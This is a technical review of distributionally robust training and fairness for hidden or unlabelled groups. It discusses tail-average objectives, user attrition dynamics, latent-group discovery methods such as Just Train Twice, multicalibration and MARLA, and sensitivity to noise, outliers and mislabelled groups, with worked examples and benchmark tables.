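Right-or-wrong losses are an extreme case. Suppose α is 5% and a classifier is wrong about 6% of people. The worst-off 5% are then all errors, so the tail average is 1, and the bound only rules out group error rates above 100%. If the classifier is wrong about 3% of people, the tail average is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, and the only way to lower it is to make fewer errors overall. Ranking models by this tail average therefore never puts a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Developers can avoid the problem by training on a loss that also depends on the model's confidence.

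Random noise causes a similar problem. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong give an example in which a straight line through the origin is fitted to data with 85% of the points on the right and 15% on the left. The right-hand points are very noisy, while the left-hand points have no noise but need a different slope. Minimizing average error fits the line to the right-hand points, with a mean error of 0.80 on the right and 1.0 on the left. The tail average at α = 15% is about 1.9 for this line, nearly twice the left group's error, because about three quarters of the 15% of points with the highest error are points on the right with large noise.

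Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, partly because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered from discrimination. Zhai and colleagues found that faulty data points can mislead the method.

### Groups that covariates can describe

Duchi and colleagues reduce the effect of noise by protecting fewer groups. Their method considers only groups that differ in their covariates, the recorded characteristics a model can use. It first averages the loss over everyone with the same covariates, which largely cancels out the noise, and then takes the worst-off α of those averages. For the line in the example above, this version of the tail average is about 1.16, much closer to the left group's error of 1.0.

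Hardly any two people have identical records, so there are no groups of identical records over which to average losses. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes gradually as covariates change, which lets the method pool losses among people with similar records. The developer sets how gradual the change should be, and this setting can take the method from ordinary average training to using individual losses again.

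The guarantee for this approach weakens quickly as the number of covariates grows. With ten covariates, halving the bound on the error can require about 2,000 times as much data. Simulations were more encouraging. Even with 50 covariates, once the method had more than about 1,000 examples, it did better for the worst-off 5% than both average training and robust training on individual losses. It also worked well when the guess about group size was poor. When the minority's true share was 15% and α was 30%, the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the best model for the two groups, whatever the size of the group used for testing.

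Duchi and colleagues also used the COMPAS dataset to predict whether people convicted of a crime would reoffend. They split the data in seven ways, such as female or not and Black or not, and measured the error rate for the worse-served group in each split, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. Average training had error rates between 37.5% and 44.6%. With α = 40%, the tail average of individual losses raised these rates by 1.2 to 7.4 points, and a squared version resembling the chi-square objective raised them by 4.0 to 10.9 points. The covariate-based method lowered them by 0.7 to 2.6 points on six of the splits and slightly raised the rate on the split by youth. The gains are small, with margins of about one point, but they show that whether robust training helps can depend on the choice of uncertainty set.

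Individual losses can be a useful guide. When the task was to predict people's judgments of how similar two words are, training on average loss did little better than chance on the hardest 5% of word pairs. Robust training on individual losses cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and the covariate-based method cut it further.

The method reduces noise but no longer protects some hidden groups, because it assumes that people with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes, whichever group they belong to. If the recorded covariates of the 50 people in the running example look like everyone else's, every set of similar records has the same rising mean as the whole population. The change then passes at every α, just as it did under group DRO when half of the 50 lived in each half of the city.

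Duchi and colleagues recognize that unrecorded factors such as income or location may affect reoffending. In an extension of the method, the developer specifies how much such factors could shift the expected loss among people with the same covariates. A larger allowance protects more hidden groups but lets more noise back in, until the method again relies on individual losses alone. The developer can't determine the right allowance from the data, because the data don't include those factors.

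### When badly served people leave

So far α has described a fixed population. If people can leave a service that works badly for them, a group that starts above the protected share may shrink below it. Hashimoto and colleagues describe each group's size with a simple rule:

users next round = users now × ν(R) + new arrivals

R is the group's mean loss, and ν(R) is the share of its users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round, and users leave at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a 40% error rate settles at 2,500. The second group ends up with 20% of the users despite having half of the arrivals. Training on average loss then gives that group less weight, which can raise its error rate further.

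This can happen even if the groups start out equal. Suppose the correct answer is always −1 for one group and 1 for the other, the model gives everybody the same number, and the loss R is the squared distance from the correct answer. In each round, a share e^(−R) of each group's users stays. With equal groups, 0 minimizes the average loss and gives both groups a loss of 1. If one group reaches 51% of users, the model moves 0.02 towards that group's answer, so its loss falls to 0.96 while the other's rises to 1.04. In the next round the larger group has 51.1% of users, and the gap keeps growing. Whether a small gap grows or closes depends on how much one group's loss rises when the other's falls, and on how readily users leave.

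Robust training can stop this process. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a group's share stays above a chosen minimum if its loss stays below a certain level and the group makes up enough of the new arrivals. They concede that the condition on losses is hard to verify in practice. In their simulation where average training eventually drove one group away, the chi-square method kept accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test of unequal groups, accuracy for the minority was 75% when it made up 1% of the data.

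Other researchers have since extended the model. *Stay or Stray* (2026) lets the arrival rates of majority and niche users change along with the classifier. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) studies users who choose among several services, each of which learns from its own users, and proves that the services can settle into a state where each is overspecialized.

People do not always leave when a service treats them badly. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examined drivers on an online platform and counted them as having left if they received no new reviews by a later date. Minority drivers were less likely to leave than other drivers, and there was no evidence that new minority drivers left more often than other new drivers. Facing discrimination from customers is different from using a bad model, and some drivers may have no better alternative. But the result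 means that a provider can't assume that people who stay are well served.

### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested robust training with people. They built autocomplete systems that suggest the next word of a tweet, for two dialects that they call African-American English and Standard-American English. They used five training sets of 366,361 tweets each, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained two systems on each set, one with average training and one with the chi-square method.

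Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects on an on-screen keyboard, using one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. The study had 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect and collected 1,000 responses.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated user retention because running a real service and tracking who left would have cost too much. They used the responses to estimate how satisfaction and willingness to continue varied with the mix of dialects in the training data, then put these estimates into the rule for group sizes. In the simulation, robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect.

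These figures are encouraging but indirect evidence. The study assigned workers to a dialect, so they may not normally write that way. The satisfaction score measured how happy they were with the whole job, including its slow on-screen keyboard. A separate question about the suggestions served only as a quality check.

Contrary to the theory, satisfaction under robust training was higher for the minority dialect than for the majority dialect. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss measured how well the system predicted the next word, which was only roughly what the workers cared about. The mathematical guarantee applies to the loss, so it covers satisfaction only to the extent that lower loss means higher satisfaction.

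### Missing people and small samples

All the methods here reweight people who are already in the data, so they cannot give any weight to someone who is absent. If the 50 people in the running example stop answering the survey after the change, the remaining 950 are all at 6.3. The tail average then appears to have risen from 6.0 to 6.3 at every α, and the change passes. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that no algorithm can control the loss of a group that almost never appears in the sample.

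Some forms of DRO allow for kinds of people or examples that are not in the data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Duchi and Namkoong note that these methods are practical only in restricted settings. The developer also has to decide what counts as a small move, which amounts to guessing what the missing people are like.

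A smaller α protects smaller groups but leaves less data to learn from. With 1,000 people, the tail average depends on the scores of 50 people when α = 5% and ten when α = 1%. Duchi and colleagues bound the error of their estimate in an ideal case, where the developer can observe several outcomes for each set of covariates. The bound is proportional to 1/α and, with enough outcomes for each set, to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. Lowering α from 20% to 5% quadruples the bound, and the developer needs 16 times as many people, each with 16 times as many observed outcomes, to bring it back down.

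Broader uncertainty sets can require even more data. Duchi and Namkoong proved that for the chi-square version, the error shrinks at roughly the usual rate, so halving it takes about four times as much data. For some sets that allow more extreme reweighting, halving it takes about eight times as much, and no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

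## Can hidden groups be found in the data?

A developer can find a hidden group only if it leaves some pattern in the data. Its members may be the people a first model gets wrong, they may resemble one another, or a simple rule may pick them out. Methods based on each of these assumptions can train without group labels, but many of their best benchmark scores depend on group labels that developers used to choose the settings.

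### Why some assumption is necessary

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) points out that maximizing worst-group accuracy has no general solution without any group labels. If a classifier is right about 990 of 1,000 people, the other ten could form a group on which its accuracy is zero. Any classifier that makes a mistake has such a group, so worst-group accuracy over all conceivable groupings can't help a developer choose between imperfect classifiers.

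The tail average avoids this problem by protecting only groups above a chosen size, but these include sets of people who have nothing in common except that the model happens to do badly on them. Jain and colleagues argue that in practice people care about coherent groups. A developer who can describe what coherent groups look like can focus on protecting those.

### Groups where a first model errs

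The method in *Just Train Twice* assumes that the first model's mistakes are concentrated in the hidden groups. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the average loss, but stop early, before it can memorize unusual examples.
2. List the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Copy the listed examples, so that each appears λ times in every pass through the data while all others appear once.
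4. Train a second model on the average loss over the enlarged dataset.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out when such a list will be informative. Let ρ be the share of examples for which a shortcut, such as the background of a bird photograph, gives the right answer. Let ε be the probability that the first model departs from the shortcut. The model is then wrong with probability ε when the shortcut works and 1 − ε when it fails. The share of its mistakes that come from the minority, the examples where the shortcut fails, is

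(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95, so the minority makes up only 5% of the data. If ε is 0.02, the minority accounts for 72% of the first model's mistakes. If ε is 0.1, its share falls to 32%. The list of mistakes is therefore much less useful if the first model often errs for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

The actual list for Waterbirds was more mixed than one might expect from the 72%. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but they made up only 19% of the list. About half of the list were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. *Just Train Twice* suggests that the model got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each listed picture for a random one from the same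 group made almost no difference, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular pictures.

Training on the tail average also emphasizes examples with high losses, but it chooses them again at every step. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the emphasized examples ranged from 1% to 10% during training. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for the fixed list. Updating the list every 10 passes instead of every 50 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 77.1%. *Just Train Twice* does not establish why a fixed list works better.

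### Groups that form clusters

Another approach is to group similar people or examples. GEORGE, a 2020 method that Garg and colleagues describe, clusters the internal representations of an ordinary model and then applies group DRO as if the clusters were labelled groups. Mistakes in the clustering carry over into the training.

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, show that a developer can protect clusters without first locating them. They assume that each person comes from one of several hidden groups, each with its own distribution of recorded features. Where the distributions overlap, nobody can be sure who belongs to which group. Dai and colleagues therefore make predictions that are calibrated for a whole family of plausible clusterings at once. They count a person's error either towards the most likely group or towards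 every group in proportion to the person's probability of belonging to it.

With this approach, the bound on a group's average calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of predictions, so halving the bound takes four times as many predictions. If the developer finds the clusters first and then predicts, halving the bound takes eight times as many, and the clusters must be well separated.

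Like Duchi and colleagues' covariate-based method, this one assumes that outcomes depend on a person's recorded features but not directly on their group. It therefore can't protect people who fare worse for an unrecorded reason.

Jain and colleagues instead group validation examples by the training examples they depend on. They estimate how much each training example raised or lowered a model's confidence in the right answer for each validation example, and they treat validation examples that depend on an unusual set of training examples as a group. For each class, the method finds the direction in which these patterns of dependence vary most and uses it to select 35% of the examples. It then removes the training examples that most harm the groups with high losses and trains a new model.

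This version, Auto-D3M, uses no group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 83.8% on CelebA. It can require a lot of computation, because estimating the influence of training examples typically involves training about 100 models, each on half of the data.

### Groups that a rule can describe

A developer can also specify a large class of rules and protect every group that one of them describes, such as people who are "under 30, self-employed, renting and new to the area". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a guarantee of this kind, called multicalibration, for models that predict probabilities.

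In every group in the class that makes up at least a share α of the population, members with a predicted value of v must have an average true probability within a tolerance τ of v. This must hold for every v, though a small fraction of each group can be exempt. If a lender's model gives some self-employed renters a 30% chance of repaying, about 30% of them should repay.

Suppose 20 of the 100 loan applicants from a poor community would repay. Predicting 20% for each of them is calibrated for the community as a whole, but unfair to any who are clearly good risks. If a rule in the class picks out ten applicants who would all repay, and such people make up at least a share α of the population, the predictions for those ten must rise to nearly 100%. The predictions for the other 90 then fall to about 11%.

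To reach this guarantee, the algorithm starts with any set of predictions and searches for a group and a predicted value where the average is off by too much. It corrects those predictions and searches again until it finds no more violations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the number of training examples it needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (τ^5.5 × α^1.5)

Because of the logarithm, the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of rules. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 200 groups defined by one attribute and about 63 million defined by four, but moving from the first class to the second multiplies the bound by only about 3.4. Greater precision raises the bound much more, since halving τ multiplies it by 45.

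Computing time is the bigger obstacle, because in general it grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, assuming standard cryptography is secure, this time can be greatly reduced only when the class of groups has a convenient structure. Multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. Correcting an existing model in this way often lowers its mean squared error, and any increase is less than 6τ.

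Multi-group learning extends the idea from calibration to losses. In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu (2021) proved that an algorithm can find a predictor f that, with high probability, satisfies the following for every group g in the class at once:

R_g(f) ≤ min over h of R_g(h) + C × √(log(number of models × number of groups) / n_g)

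Here R_g is the mean loss on group g, n_g is the number of training examples from the group, h ranges over a set of comparison models and C is a constant. Every group's loss is close to the lowest that any comparison model achieves on that group. The gap can be larger for small groups, and halving the bound on the gap takes four times as many examples from the group. The groups may overlap.

Multi-group learning compares a model's error on each group with the best result available for that group, much as Słowik and Bottou suggest for group DRO, so a group that is hard to predict can't dominate the training. The predictor with the stronger guarantee of coming close to these best results is complicated and partly random. Tosh and Hsu also offer a simpler one, a list of rules of the form "if the person is in group g, use model h". Its guarantee is weaker, and halving the gap between a group's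 error and its best result can take eight times as much data.

Both guarantees depend on which attributes have been recorded. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the available attributes may be too limited to identify which members of a community are good risks. If the only recorded attribute is membership in that community, a prediction of 20% for every member passes the test.

### Labels used for tuning

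A method that trains without group labels still has settings to choose, such as when to stop training. As with group DRO, researchers usually choose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels. When *Just Train Twice* chose settings by average accuracy instead, its method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

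In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence more widely by comparing their own method, MARLA, with 24 others on seven datasets. When no group labels were available, they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the worst class, such as waterbirds or landbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four of the datasets as pairs of figures, the first for tuning without group labels and the second for tuning with them. GRACE contains records of 22,404 patients with heart attacks and related conditions, and MIMIC-IV contains records from a Boston hospital.

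| Dataset | Average training | Just Train Twice | Tail average (CVaR) | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% / 86.7% | 75.5% / 75.5% | 90.1% / 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% / 81.1% | 60.2% / 62.2% | 82.8% / 85.0% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 67.2% / 90.2% | 88.7% / 88.9% | 94.2% / 95.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 72.1% / 71.9% | 38.3% / 76.2% | 78.2% / 79.0% |

Without labels for tuning, Just Train Twice did worse than average training on CelebA and much worse on GRACE. The tail average collapsed on MIMIC-IV, where its average accuracy also fell to 54.8%, compared with 80.0% for average training. With labels for tuning, the tail average did better than average training on MIMIC-IV. The objective was the same in both cases, so the labels helped by letting developers avoid bad settings.

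The drop for Just Train Twice on the two image datasets is approximate, because Gourabathina and colleagues copied the higher scores from the 2021 paper and measured the lower ones themselves. Implementations can differ a great deal: Jain and colleagues measured 63.6% for the same method on Waterbirds, even with labels for tuning. But the drops were also large on both datasets in the 2021 experiments, which used a single implementation.

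Researchers still rely on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares use group labels to select the final model, including those designed to work without them. *ProME* (2026) infers groups during training but uses true group membership in the validation data.

The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation pictures, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. For a hidden group, however, the difficulty is knowing what to label, because somebody has to suspect that backgrounds matter before they can label them.

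### A method that needs less tuning

MARLA stands for "misclassification aware rank-limited adaptation". It makes a small correction to an ordinary model instead of training a new one.

1. Train a model on the average loss, using 80% of the training data.
2. For each example in the other 20%, compute u, the probability that the model gives to wrong answers. Weight the example in proportion to exp(γu), where γ is a positive number, so that examples the model handles badly count for more.
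3. Look at the model's internal representations of these examples, which are long lists of numbers, and find the few directions in which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the model's output scores that depends only on those directions, again giving more weight to the badly handled examples.

The small number of directions limits how much the correction can disturb the rest of the model. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole final layer instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% for MARLA. Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On Waterbirds, a method that combines many diverse classifiers scored slightly higher, at 91.0%.

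These results are the best evidence so far that a developer can help hidden groups without any group labels, but the task may be harder outside these benchmarks. On Waterbirds and CelebA, each group lies within a single class. Blond men, for example, all belong to the blond class, so a developer who chooses settings by accuracy on the worst class is indirectly using information about the worst group. That information would be missing if a hidden group were spread evenly across classes. The GRACE scores are also little evidence of whether a model can identify patients in danger. Only 3.6% of these patients died in hospital, so predicting survival for everyone would be right about 96% of the time.

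Gourabathina and colleagues list several limits of MARLA. The model's confidence can be a poor indicator of who is badly served, for instance when the training data contain wrong or deliberately corrupted labels. MARLA can correct failures only if they appear in the data set aside for the correction and are concentrated in a few directions. It also can't recover information that the original model never captured.

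### Protecting only the known groups

Developers often have labels for some groups but not others. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that group DRO can then backfire. When a population is divided into two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission from the group DRO objective allows an optimal solution that gives it a higher loss than average training would. The only exception is when average training was already optimal for the remaining groups.

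An example with three possible models shows how this can happen. The table gives each model's mean loss for two labelled groups and one hidden group.

| | Group A (70%) | Group B (20%) | Hidden group (10%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.230 |
| Model 3 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.224 |

Average training selects model 1. Group DRO with labels for A and B selects model 2, because model 2 has the lowest worst loss on a labelled group, at 0.20. Choosing model 2 over model 1 raises the hidden group's loss from 0.20 to 0.50. With labels for all three groups, group DRO would select model 3. Minimizing the average loss of the worst-off 10% would also select model 3, without any labels, if everyone in a group had the same loss.

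This is because average training weights the hidden group by its 10% share, while group DRO over A and B gives it no weight of its own. The hidden group is then safe only if what helps A and B also helps it, which may well be the case. If model 2 had a loss of 0.10 on the hidden group, group DRO would still select model 2 and the hidden group would gain. The proposition would still hold, but for group A, whose loss would double from 0.10 to 0.20 if it were left out.

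The proposition therefore means that harm to an omitted group is possible, not that it always happens or how often. Gourabathina and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the hidden group needed the opposite shortcut from the labelled groups. Across 12 settings, the hidden group's accuracy was 6 to 40 points lower with group DRO than with average training. But they designed the data to create this conflict, and their version of group DRO gave no weight to the hidden group's examples. In real data, members of a hidden group often belong to labelled groups, so training would give them at least some weight.

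Their tests on real data were more reassuring. One involved detecting toxic online comments. The developers' labels covered only mentions of Black people, but the test also covered other identities. Worst-group accuracy across all of them was 66.7% with group DRO and 48.0% with average training. On chest X-rays with labels only for race, accuracy for the worst combination of race and gender was 69.6% with group DRO and 41.7% with average training. Protecting the known groups evidently helped some of the others, probably because the models made similar errors on both.

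### Filling in missing labels

If some examples have group labels, a developer can use them to predict the rest. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains one model to predict the missing labels and then applies group DRO to the predicted groups. On four image datasets, this did better than methods that use no group labels, even though only 1% to 33% of the examples were labelled. The bound on its worst-group loss depends on how many labelled examples come from the smallest group, so a developer needs to label more examples when a group is rare.

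Two more recent methods address cases where developers don't know the relevant groups or lose the group labels after development. In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that developers have data on sensitive attributes such as race and sex but don't know which combinations matter. One network uses these attributes to assign each person partly to several learned groups. Separate networks then make predictions for each group from the non-sensitive attributes. The training objective gives 95% of its weight to the average loss and 5% to the loss of the worst learned group.

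The gains on real data were modest. On records of law students, the method's mean squared error for the worst group was 0.813, compared with 0.827 for the best existing method that kept sensitive attributes out of its predictions and 0.818 for an ordinary network that used every attribute. On US census data, the corresponding errors were 0.0047, 0.0053 and 0.0046, so the ordinary network did slightly better. Much of the advantage over methods that exclude sensitive attributes may therefore come from letting those attributes influence predictions through the group assignments. A simpler version that assumed linear relationships worked in simulations, but on the real data it sometimes learned nearly identical groups or failed to converge.

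In medical imaging, attributes such as the patient's age band or the picture's quality are often missing once a model is in use. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that predicts these attributes from the image and uses a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. Other robust training methods can then use these probabilities in place of group labels. Li and colleagues added CAPRA to five such methods on three datasets, and worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. For the best method on photographs of the retina, it rose from 66.9% to 79.0%. The exception was a chest X-ray model that was already doing well, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

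On the retinal photographs, most of the improvement in calibration came from increasing the labelled share from 2% to 5%. Li and colleagues warn that the estimated attributes are not the patients' true characteristics, and that tests at more hospitals are needed. The developer also has to decide which attributes to estimate. The attribute most closely linked to failure was age for retinal photographs but lesion location for skin photographs, so a list of attributes that works for one kind of image may miss the groups that matter in another.

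## Can noise, bad data or gaming mislead a worst-case objective?

Worst-case objectives give the most weight to the lowest scores and the highest losses, where data errors also tend to collect. Methods from robust statistics, which are designed to tolerate faulty data, instead discard extreme points or reduce their weight. A neglected minority and a batch of corrupted records can both appear as a small set of very high losses, and an adversary can create such a set on purpose. Hashimoto and colleagues recognized this conflict in 2018 but left open whether an algorithm can be both fair to hidden groups and robust to outliers.

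### Noise in wellbeing reports

Random error can make it look as if some people are badly off when nobody is. Suppose everyone's true life satisfaction is 6, but their answers include a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean report is still 6, because the errors cancel out. But the lowest tenth of reports comes from people whose errors happened to be large and negative, so its mean is

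6 − 1.5 × 1.755 ≈ 3.4

The figure 1.755 is how far the lowest tenth of a normal distribution lies below the mean, on average, in standard deviations.

If errors are independent, averaging k reports per person reduces the standard deviation of the error in each person's score to 1.5/√k. The table shows the effect on this example and on the running example, where 950 people rise from 6.0 to 6.3 and 50 fall from 7.0 to 5.0.

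| Reports averaged per person | Lowest tenth, everyone at 6 | Running example, lowest 5% before | Running example, lowest 5% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 4.68 | 4.47 | 4.48 |
| 9 | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.84 |
| No error | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

With one report per person, the tail average rises and the harmful change passes, because only about a fifth of the lowest 5% of reports come from the 50 people who lost. The rest come from the majority, whose true scores went up. With nine reports per person, about two thirds of the lowest 5% come from those 50 people, and the objective correctly rejects the change.

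Two reports from each person are enough to tell whether a low tail average is mostly noise. An analyst can select the lowest tenth by their first reports, then average their second reports. If everyone's true score is 6, that average will be about 6. If true scores vary, the analyst will select some of the wrong people, so the two-report average will be too high on average, while the ordinary tail average of single reports will be too low. For example, if true scores are normally distributed around 6 and the noise is also normal, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, the true tail average is 3.4, which lies between the single-report figure of 2.3 and the two-report figure of 4.1.

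Neither method removes errors that persist. Someone who always chooses low numbers will look badly off however often the survey repeats the question.

### When robust training collapses into ordinary training

In classification, reweighting individual examples can have less effect than it seems. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied uncertainty sets that limit total reweighting, such as the chi-square set. They proved that with right-or-wrong losses, these sets have the same problem as the tail average, because the robust objective ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary accuracy until the worst-case loss reaches its maximum of 1.

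This is because all wrong answers have the same loss, so the worst distribution gives them all the same extra weight. Under the chi-square set with radius r, a classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of

e + √(r × e × (1 − e))

until this reaches 1. With r = 1, an error rate of 10% becomes 40% and one of 20% becomes 60%. The formula contains only the total error rate, so it makes no difference whether the errors are scattered or all fall on one group.

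Hu and colleagues showed that training on a loss that also depends on the model's confidence doesn't fully solve the problem. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the original population. With limited data and a yes-or-no task, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle at any point where robust training settles. A steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

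Their remedy is to let the user define groups and reweight whole groups instead of individual examples. On a census dataset, they used the two possible answers as the groups and measured the error rate under the worst allowed mix of the two. It was 30.4% with both ordinary training and individual reweighting. Group reweighting lowered it to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. The remedy doesn't help a group that nobody has thought to define.

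The collapse is specific to classification. When the target is a number on a scale, such as a life satisfaction score, developers can train and test on the same loss. Hu and colleagues accept that robust training may then work as intended, but they warn that it can be extremely sensitive to outliers.

### Discarding outliers

Zhai and colleagues tested how outliers affect robust training on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. They trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. On the original data, robust training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. On the reduced data, it was accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but robust training got much worse and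 became unstable again.

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) sets aside a small share ε of the examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies a robust objective to the rest. It chooses again in every batch, so no example is permanently excluded. The table shows accuracy on the worst group. COMPAS had four groups, defined by race or sex, and CelebA (photographs) and CivilComments (online comments) had 16 each.

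| Dataset | Average training | Tail average | Tail average with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped on all three datasets, although the margins of error on the two larger ones were 2 to 4 points. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose α, ε and the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose a model without those labels.

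Trimming may remove the people the objective is meant to protect. After the change in the running example, the 50 people at 5.0 are the lowest 5% of scores. If an analyst trims the lowest 1%, the tail average for the worst-off 5% of those who remain is 5.25, and the change still fails. Trimming the lowest 4% removes 40 of the 50, which raises the tail average to 6.03, and the change passes.

The mathematical guarantee also requires outliers to be much rarer than members of the smallest group. Zhai and colleagues proved that every group's mean loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the trimmed tail average, and the other is

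(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. But any group with a share of at least α has a mean loss of at most σ/√α, whatever the training method. The second quantity is below this only if ε is less than about α/9. For a group of 5%, the guarantee therefore adds nothing once ε is above about 0.55%.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a trimming step like DORO's to a softer form of DRO, which still tends to give outliers too much weight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

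Another approach considers how an example is unusual as well as how high its loss is. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, compute each example's gradient, which describes how to change the model's parameters to fit that example better. They expect gradients from a neglected group to point in similar directions, and each outlier's gradient to point in a direction of its own. Their method, GraSP, looks for dense clusters of gradients, discards isolated points as outliers and applies group DRO to the clusters.

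Zeng and colleagues scored how well the clusters matched the true groups in simulated data with four groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what chance would give. Flipping 5% of the labels left GraSP's score at 0.69, while the score of GEORGE, the older clustering method, fell from 0.60 to 0.46. Their evidence on accuracy after training is harder to rely on, because both methods' results on contaminated bird photographs match those on online comments to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. GraSP could also mistake a very small or varied group for outliers, because its members wouldn't form a dense cluster.

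The conflict Hashimoto and colleagues described therefore remains. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for protecting unlabelled groups and defences against corrupted data can work against each other, because both single out examples that are unusual or hard to learn. Combining the two did not remove the trade-off.

### Wrong group labels

Group labels can also be wrong. People may hide their religion or sexual orientation in a survey, and a postcode is only a rough guide to someone's income. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculated how much such errors can weaken a guarantee. Suppose a model's error rate on a labelled group is within a set limit, and the labelled group is the same size as the true one. If a share γ of the true members have the wrong label, the true group's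 error rate can exceed the limit by at most γ. For example, with a limit of 20% and a tenth of the true members mislabelled, the true group's error rate is at most 30%.

The same reasoning applies to life satisfaction, but the possible gap is ten times as large because the scale runs from 0 to 10. If a tenth of the members are mislabelled, the group's true mean could be up to one point below its measured mean. The gap is usually smaller. In the running example, if 5 of the 50 harmed people are missing from the labelled group and 5 people from the majority are in it by mistake, the group's measured mean after the change is 5.13 instead of 5.0.

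Wang and colleagues also propose a robust method that requires the model to meet the limit for every group that differs from the labelled one by no more than γ. This protects the true group, but can be too cautious if the developer overestimates γ. The developer also needs evidence of how often the labels are wrong, such as a small sample with both true and noisy labels.

### Badly served or hard to predict

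Even with correct data and labels, a high loss can mean two different things. A better model might exist for the group, or the recorded data might not allow better predictions. Minimax regret separates the two by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define it as choosing the model f that solves

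min over f of max over P of [ R_P(f) − min over h of R_P(h) ]

where P ranges over the groups or other distributions to protect, h over the available models, and R_P is the mean loss on P. The difference in brackets is the regret. This is close to the subtraction that Słowik and Bottou suggest for group DRO.

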